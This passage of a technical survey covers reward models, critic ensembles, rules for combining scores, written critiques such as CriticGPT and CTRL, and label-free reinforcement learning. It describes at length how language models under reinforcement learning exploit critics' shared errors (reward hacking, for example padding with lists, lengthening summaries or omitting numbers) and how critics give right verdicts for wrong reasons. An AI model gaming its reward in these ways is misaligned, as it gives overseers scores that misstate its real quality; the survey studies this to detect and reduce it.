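*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its own most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win a vote among its samples, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

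*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that voting worked only for models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, improved at first on science questions but collapsed after 500 training steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every setting.

Keeping the answers varied can help. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) added a reward for novelty to the majority vote. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on unlabelled problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested it on the 2025 problems. The model solved 17.1% on a single attempt, compared with 4.6% after training with TTRL, an earlier voting method. With 16 attempts per problem, the figures were 42.0% and 18.5%. The model is small, so these results may not carry over to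 the largest models.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when label-free training works. It analyses whether the errors in the votes across a batch have a shared component. Errors with no shared component can largely cancel when training averages over many questions, much as the 60 scattered labels did less harm than the 60 desert cows.

The reward can also come from a different model. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores each answer by the average log probability that a separate model gives to the answer's words. The model in training can't raise this score merely by being consistent with itself, but a fluent error would still earn a high reward if the second model also gave it a high probability.

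## Critics that give a score

A classifier that retrains on its own labels has nothing to correct its confident errors. A reward model learns from people's preferences to give each answer a numerical score, which offers a correction from outside the classifier. Developers use the score to pick the best of several answers or to train the model that writes them. But a reward model has its own training distribution, and choosing answers by their score tends to lead to answers outside it.

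### Learning a score from comparisons

Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. Each training example therefore consists of a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that a person preferred, and the answer y⁻ that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the scores r into the probability of that preference:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

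Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this causes trouble when a developer combines several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score for each answer. Suppose one model scores two answers 10 and 12, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both minimums come from the second model, so the first has no influence. To prevent this, they add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which keeps the scores for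 every prompt centred near zero.

### How selection finds the critic's errors

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose a critic scores 16 equally good answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The errors average out to about zero, but the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error, so the critic overrates it by about 1.77 on average. Selecting it gains nothing, since the answers are equally good. With 1,000 answers, the critic overrates the highest-scoring one by about 3.24 on average.

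Selection usually helps, because real answers differ in quality. If quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 2.50 above average. Half of that reflects higher quality, so the winner is 1.25 better than a random answer. A perfect critic would have picked an answer 1.77 better.

This example assumes that errors are equally large for all answers. A critic is likely to make larger errors on answers unlike its training examples, and a longer search is more likely to find such answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has an odd format that the critic overrates by 6 points. A sample of 16 includes at least one such answer 1.6% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 does 63% of the time. The critic will usually give that answer the highest score. A test on ordinary answers would barely reveal the flaw, since it raises the average score by only 0.006.

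Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes further, because it changes which answers the language model writes. It adjusts the model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training and λ sets the price of moving away from it. The best solution makes π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ). With λ = 0.5, overrating an answer by 2 points multiplies its probability relative to other answers by e⁴, or about 55. Researchers call this exploitation of a critic's errors reward hacking or overoptimisation. A larger λ limits it, but also holds back real improvements, because the penalty does not depend on whether the score is right.

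### Averaging several critics

Averaging the scores of several critics reduces the errors they do not share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps against selection. If J critics have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

The table applies this to the choice among 16 equally good answers, with σ = 1 and normally distributed errors.

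| Critics | Error correlation | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

If critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four critics are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and no number of critics is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models from three families and found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four critics share.

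They also prove an upper bound for K candidate answers, √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the mean's error. The bound holds for errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, even if the errors on different answers are not independent. For four critics with a correlation of 0.5 and 16 answers, the bound is 1.86 and the actual value is 1.40. Increasing the number of answers from 16 to 256 raises the bound by a factor of only 1.41.

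### Why pretraining seeds matter more

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how to make the members of a reward-model ensemble differ. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

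On held-out comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models agreed with people 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. This is another example of underspecification, where the new inputs come from selecting the best answer.

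Reward models shared more errors with models from the same pretraining run than with models from other runs. When one model scored an answer highest, others from its run gave that answer higher scores than models from other runs did. This gap persisted in larger models.

Ensembles of five showed the same pattern. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the critics' errors. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data also favoured ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

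Like the language models that separated late in training, reward models from one pretraining run probably can't differ much because they share a training history. Reward models pretrained with different seeds start with different features, but they still learn from the same preferences and the same kind of text.

Even using different pretraining seeds did not remove the failures that all ensemble members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became very short and left out numbers, which avoids errors by containing fewer claims. On that task, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

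The experiments date from 2023 and used small models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move answers into regions where every ensemble member extrapolates wrongly in the same way.

### Rules for combining scores

A developer can penalise disagreement between critics instead of simply averaging their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three common rules and the assumptions behind them. Suppose eight critics score an answer 2 and two score it −2. The mean μ is 1.20 and the sample variance s² is 2.84.

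| Rule | Formula | What it assumes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | Uncertainty about the score needs no penalty | 1.20 |
| Minimum | min rᵢ | The lowest score could be the right one, however many critics disagree | −2.00 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | μ − c · s², here with c = 0.5 | The possible scores follow a normal distribution, and their spread reflects the likely error | −0.22 |

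Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the critics with low scores but pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. The worst score the adversary can achieve, including this cost, is

−b · ln(average of exp(−rᵢ / b)),

where b sets the cost. A very large b gives the mean, and a b close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2b), so the multiple c corresponds to 1/(2b).

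For the ten critics above, the formula gives −0.46 when b = 1 and −1.60 when b = 0.25. The variance rule with the matching c = 2 gives −4.49, which is lower than any critic's score, so no weighting of the critics could justify it. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few critics. With five, its typical relative error is about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed.

In practice, the choice of rule for combining the critics' scores has mattered little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually performed best or close to best and that the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better for small reward models on summaries. If all ten critics give a bad answer a score of 2, all three rules return 2.

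### Whether disagreement tracks error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports an early test with a discouraging result. Gleave and Irving built ensembles by copying one pretrained model, giving each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuning it on a different random half of the comparisons. They hoped to use disagreement between the copies for active learning, in which the system chooses which comparisons to ask people about.

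One experiment tested ways to choose which comparisons of Reddit summaries to label, using a model with 417 million parameters and a limit of 4,096 labels. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one that seemed most informative. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement did not significantly beat random choice, and neither did two other uncertainty-based methods.

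To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth, so that they could measure each ensemble's exact error on every comparison. The rank correlation between error and disagreement among members was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained about 13% of the variation at best. The ensemble's overall probabilities were still well calibrated, so they gave a fair estimate of how often people would disagree with its choice. But disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which comparisons it had got wrong through lack of data.

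Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and the later results on pretraining seeds support this. But Gleave and Irving tested only one task, and their system could choose only among existing pairs of summaries. Active learning might help more if the system could request new pairs.

Better ensembles would not remove the problem entirely, because Afrin and Shihab prove that the critics' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the critics share. Suppose every critic gives a list-formatted answer a score of 2. The answer's true score may be 2, or it may be 0 with every critic overrating lists by 2 points. The critics' scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

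Disagreement can even fall as the ensemble becomes easier to exploit. If the critics' errors all have variance σ², the expected variance among their scores is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

For four critics with σ = 1, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 halves their disagreement from 0.75 to 0.375, but raises the average overrating of the winner from 0.88 to 1.40.

Detecting an error that critics share requires outside evidence, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Afrin and Shihab used such checks in a small test of five critics on 120 grade-school problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem. A very weak language model wrote the candidates, and only about 37% of the problems had a correct one. Choosing candidates by the critics' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the critic that had looked best beforehand. Minimum, variance-penalised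 and weighted scores did not do detectably better than the mean. Averaging the five critics clearly reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated, but it raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points over a typical single critic.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Reward models trained on the same data with the same settings can give the same answer very different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten such models. The variance among their scores for a single answer was typically above 3, a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers also varied from model to model, so the models' scores didn't differ only by a constant offset.

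However, the ten were final layers on top of one shared network, which the researchers had frozen after some initial training. They then trained the layers for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so much of the spread may come from the layers' random starting weights. The spread also cannot include uncertainty about the shared network's features.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to limit how far the language model moves. They multiply each answer's share of the KL penalty by that answer's variance σ², so the best solution is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r / (λσ²)). With λ = 1, a score of 2 multiplies an answer's relative probability by 7.4 if the variance is 1 and by 1.6 if it is 4.

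The researchers trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times without it, and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. The share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. The method made results more consistent but did not significantly change their average quality. It also reduced the risk of ending up worse than the starting model in six other settings, but with artificial noise. The researchers drew each score at random from an interval and treated the interval's midpoint as the truth, so the critic had no systematic error to exploit.

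Hahami and colleagues argue that a reward model should output a distribution of possible scores. An ensemble provides a rough one. A method that needs less compute keeps one network and calculates a normal distribution over the weights of its final layer. The distribution is useful only if it is wide where the score is likely to be wrong. Ordinary preference labels make that harder to learn, because a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99% confidence. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the confidence and training on it.

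### Caution built into the language model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

so the score measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. DPO can also overoptimise, because it treats scores learned from limited data as if they were exact.

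*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to language models themselves. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one copy of the model on each with a modified DPO loss. It gives each answer the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two copies give three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.2, 0.7. The minimums are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so without the correction PEPO would give the answers probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The middle answer becomes the most likely because each of the other two has a probability of only 0.1 under one of the copies.

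The theorem guarantees that PEPO competes with any policy whose answers the comparisons cover well, whereas the guarantee for ordinary DPO requires good coverage of every policy. PEPO also outperformed DPO in experiments with language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But the theorem assumes a finite set of prompts and answers, and a model that can learn each answer's probability separately. It therefore leaves out the shared extrapolation that produced the lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

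Training a model cautiously in one stage may not protect it in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value is meant to keep the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with three small reward models as the critic. To measure damage, they added up how far reward rose above accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

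Their measurements do not support their proposal that high β narrows the model's answers and pushes them away from the critic's training data. The models' word choices, measured by entropy, were almost equally varied at all three values of β, and the most cautious model's answers were the closest to the critic's training data. However, disagreement among the critics rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

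The damage figures are also fragile. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between reward and accuracy reached −3 million at one point, probably because the measured starting accuracy was zero and the calculation divided by it. Negative gaps count as no damage, so the total for that run may be misleadingly low. β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their starting models. The result justifies testing whether caution carries over to later training, but it is weak evidence that caution generally backfires.

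### Searching for answers that divide the critics

Disagreement can also help developers find a critic's failures before a language model exploits them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, introduce a method called PMDC that searches for the comparisons on which two reward models differ most. It works as follows:

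1. Collect many prompts without labels, and have various language models answer each one.
2. Score every answer with every reward model, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each pair of reward models A and B, find the prompts and answers y₁ and y₂ with the largest value of |[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|, where s is the rescaled score.
4. Ask a judge which answer is better, and credit the reward model that agrees.
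5. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses to rank the reward models.

If A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 and B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the difference in step 3 is |0.7 − (−0.5)| = 1.2. If A and B give the same scores, the difference is zero and the comparison would not help to rank A and B.

Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models, using 1,000 prompts with five answers each. They took the ten most disputed comparisons for each of the 45 pairs of models, which left only 450 for the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025. On a sample of 200 comparisons, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The ranking of the reward models was stable across five repetitions with new prompts, but varied much more when comparisons were chosen at random.

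The best reward model agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed comparisons and the worst on 24.9%. The worst had ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions. These percentages do not measure general accuracy, because in a dispute between two models, one is normally right and the other wrong. The ten rates average 50%, and the worst model may still be right on most ordinary comparisons. The rescaling could also affect the ranking, because a model whose scores are widely spread will mostly face disputes in which its preference is strong.

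In the disputed comparisons, some reward models preferred short answers even when the question needed a detailed explanation. This is the opposite of the bias that lengthened summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Other reward models missed differences in literary quality or technical depth, or applied the same standard to every kind of task.

Training on disputed comparisons may repair some of these failures. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, which raised its overall score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%. The model gained 4.5 points on mathematics but lost 5.4 on a test of whether answers stay on topic and 1.6 on safety. They did not report a comparison with 4,500 randomly chosen examples, so the extra labels alone might explain the overall gain.

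PMDC's ten reward models came from several developers and pretrained models, so they can differ in more ways than the members of the ensembles that Gleave and Irving tested, and their disagreements are more likely to expose an error. But if all ten overrate the same answer by the same amount, the differences in step 3 don't change, and the error doesn't make the search more likely to select that answer.

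## Critics that write out their objections

If a critic gives a bad answer a high score, nobody can check the score without judging the answer again. A written critique names a particular fault, which someone can look for. The usual procedure is:

1. A model proposes a label or an answer for an input.
2. The critic reads both and writes its objections, often quoting the part it objects to.
3. A judge checks the objections and gives a verdict. The judge may be a person, another model or the critic itself.
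4. If the verdict is "wrong", the judge or the first model supplies a corrected label, which can go back to the critic.

Suppose a classifier labels a cow in a desert "camel", and a critic gives that label a score of 0.3 out of 1. The score may be low because of the animal, because the photograph is blurred, or because the critic was trained on few desert photographs. If the critic instead writes "the animal has horns and no hump", anyone can confirm this by looking at the photograph. They can also catch a false objection, such as one that cites a hump the animal doesn't have.

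Checking the critic's objections matters because most labels are usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It makes 40 valid objections and 95 false ones. If a person judges every objection correctly, only the 10 errors that the critic missed remain. If there are two classes and the system switches the label at every objection, the number of errors rises from 50 to 105.

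### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. They worked at OpenAI and used the company's paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python. Training went as follows:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
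2. The contractor compares three model-written critiques and the bug description. Each gets ratings for whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, invents problems or makes trivial complaints, and for overall quality.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
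5. In use, a search generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage it comments on.

The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a bug description. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. Training still relies on a scalar reward model to score critiques, so reward hacking is still possible.

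On planted bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A contractor had already caught each of these errors, so the test left out ChatGPT errors that people tend to miss.

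The difference between planted and natural bugs is a distribution shift. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural errors. The search made its critiques longer and more thorough.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to output only the probability that code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This shows that the two kinds of model make different errors, but not that critics are better overall, because the researchers chose cases on which the classifier had failed.

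### Answers once rated flawless

A harder test used ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code, so they were out-of-distribution for a critic fine-tuned on code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

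The critic found hundreds of errors this way, so some of its skill transferred beyond code. But the two percentages are not directly comparable. The reviewer found a serious problem in 24% of the answers that the critic had picked out, so that figure reflects both better selection and the help that a critique gives the reviewer. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings, and nobody had an independent record of which answers were flawed.

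Critiques did not significantly help people choose between solutions to difficult competition programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose without running the code. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but generated only one critique for each solution, using an early version of the critic without the search. They suspect that the critiques didn't help because more compute went into the solutions than into the critiques. Reward models face the same problem in best-of-n sampling.

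### Invented objections

CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Changing the bonus that the search gives for each comment shifts the balance between the two, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

Teams of a person and a critic did better on this trade-off than any model alone. In each team, a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add more. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. On natural errors, raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, close to the 63%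 for CriticGPT alone.

Newer models still produce false objections, at very different rates. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested several models on 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B labelled 47% of them defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. With so few queries, the differences were not statistically significant, and these models are all now old.

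An invented objection does the most harm when the next step accepts it automatically. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer model that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem. The reviewer cited a real theorem that did not support its objection, and the solver model changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in that study often made the opposite mistake of approving faulty reasoning, which it restated in polished language.

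Even when people check every objection, false ones take up their time. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the open-source project curl stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as real bugs below 5%. In the paper's own work, more than 80 AI agents endorsed a supposed security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, although some of them were told to refute it. A single test of the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

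A critic of image labels can be useful despite many false alarms if it picks out wrong labels better than chance. *ACT as Human* (2025) used multimodal models to pick out doubtful labels for people to check. Out of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, people were sent 4,866 correctly labelled ones under random selection, 2,805 when GPT-4o reviewed its own labels, and 2,692 with the best critic from a different model.

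### Rewarding critiques that lead to a fix

A developer can test whether critiques help instead of asking people to rate them. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called CTRL. The critic started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results, without seeing those results itself. In the second stage, it wrote several critiques of the same program, and a fixed copy of the original model revised the program after reading each one. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training favoured critiques whose reward was above the group's average.

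The next table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which a revision fixed a wrong program and the share on which it broke a correct one.

| Critic | Correct programs | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| The original model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
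| CTRL after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, five rounds of revision | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

CTRL repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o in one round, but did better overall because it broke fewer. The critic from the first stage broke more than a third of the correct programs, which cancelled most of its repairs.

The critic also helped when a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote and revised the programs. Five rounds with CTRL raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, one round with CTRL raised its score only from 32.3% to 33.4%, while critiques from the untrained Qwen model raised it to 35.4%.

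Xie and colleagues then tested the critic on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the better of two GPT-4o answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. This changed both the subject matter and the model that wrote the answers. CTRL chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That was a competitive score at the time, but later critics have scored much higher. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 64.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 78.8% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 82.0% for its own critic, which has 30 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are not in this comparison and would probably do better. The paper also lists a scalar reward model at 65.0%, so CTRL's written critiques gave it no advantage over a good direct score on this benchmark.

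### Whether written judgments transfer better

A generative critic writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict or a number, while a scalar critic computes a number directly. By writing out its reasoning, a generative critic uses more computation per answer, which should help when reaching the right judgment takes several steps.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared the two kinds of critic on predicting whether a particular model would correctly finish a partly written solution. The generative critic wrote its reasoning and then an integer from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a probability. They trained both critics on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection and measured the critics' mean squared error on four sets of problems.

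| Test problems | Shift, as graded by the paper | Scalar error | Generative error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| Math500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all three shifted sets than on the original one, although it did not rise at every step. Its largest absolute improvement was on Math500. Both critics had lower errors on AIME24 than on the training distribution, probably because the model rarely solves such hard problems and a prediction near zero is usually close.

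Generative critics became reliably more accurate as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but scalar critics did not. Critics that wrote out their reasoning still needed training. GPT-5, given only instructions, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Reinforcement learning takes about 2.1 times as much computation per step with a generative critic as with a scalar one.

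Results differ on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how well critics follow different users' preferences. It contains 1,097 tasks with four answers each, which differ in style but not in correctness. For each answer, Zhou and Li wrote a request that makes it the best of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short formal answer, and a request for an explanation to teenagers calls for a long casual one. They also reworded each request twice. A critic is consistent if it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three wordings.

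| Critic | Right on pairs | Best of four chosen | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, writes a full ranking | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3-235B, scores each answer separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, used as a verifier | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

The scalar critic was as accurate as a generative critic nearly 30 times its size, and much more consistent. But a critic can be consistent without judging well. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation gave the same ranking for all three wordings more than half the time, but were right on about 55% of pairs.

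These results are compatible with those of Shan and colleagues because the critics' tasks and training differed. Shan and colleagues' critics had to follow a solution's mathematics to predict whether it would succeed. In *RMGAP*, every answer is meant to be correct, and the critic has to match an answer's style to a request, which requires little calculation. Shan and colleagues also trained both kinds of critic for the task, whereas *RMGAP* mostly compared trained scalar critics with general language models that had only been given instructions. Part of the inconsistency comes from the output format, since a model that writes out a full ranking has to choose one of 24 possible orders.

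*RRC* (2026) made a fairer comparison by training both kinds on the same preferences. Generative critics ranked answers much better than scalar ones, but were only slightly better as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. The reward from a generative critic is usually the probability of its verdict. Once the critic has written its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, which makes it a poor measure of how good the answer is.

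Several methods therefore combine written reasoning with a scalar score. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes reasoning and a scalar model scores the answer with that reasoning as input. This combination beat both a plain scalar critic and a generative one on two out-of-distribution benchmarks.

The quality of the written critiques matters a great deal. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) added critiques to the input of scalar reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons. For a small model, accuracy on reasoning and code rose from 54.5% to 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo but fell to 43.1% with critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat. A stronger starting model reached 90.3% without critiques and 87.1% with GPT-4 Turbo's. These models are old, but the results show that mistakes in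 a critique can carry over into a scalar critic's scores.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic that chooses between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that its reasons are sound. Wang, Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. A human expert preferred answer B, and gave four reasons:

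- Answer A left out the game's name.
- It used hashtags.
- It broke the length limit.
- Answer B failed to mention playing in advance, which counted against it.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini cited as strengths B's emoji and the heading that described the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters", but did not count the characters. On a new input, an answer with the same heading could easily break the limit.

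The paper turns this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. Each critic lists five reasons, and another model matches them one to one with the human's reasons. The score is the average share of human reasons matched. The best models scored only about 40%. o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The paper calls such cases "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model is hiding its goals, but the test measures only whether the stated reasons match.

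A critic's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A critic could also detect a fault and leave it out of its critique. A reader can still check any objection the critic writes down, whether or not it influenced the verdict.

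### Training on people's reasons

Rewarding only correct verdicts can make the reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a critic this way, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Their alternative multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict earns nothing. The score for the reasons is their average precision,

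(sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons),

where the precision at a reason is the share of reasons up to that point that match. If the human gave four reasons and the critic's first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If its third and fifth match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.18. The critic therefore earns more by putting the important reasons first.

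On JudgeBench, this raised the 30-billion-parameter critic from 75.7%, with rewards for verdicts alone, to 82.0%. Rationale consistency improved mainly on the kind of data used in training:

| Training | Consistency on familiar kinds of task | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Correct verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
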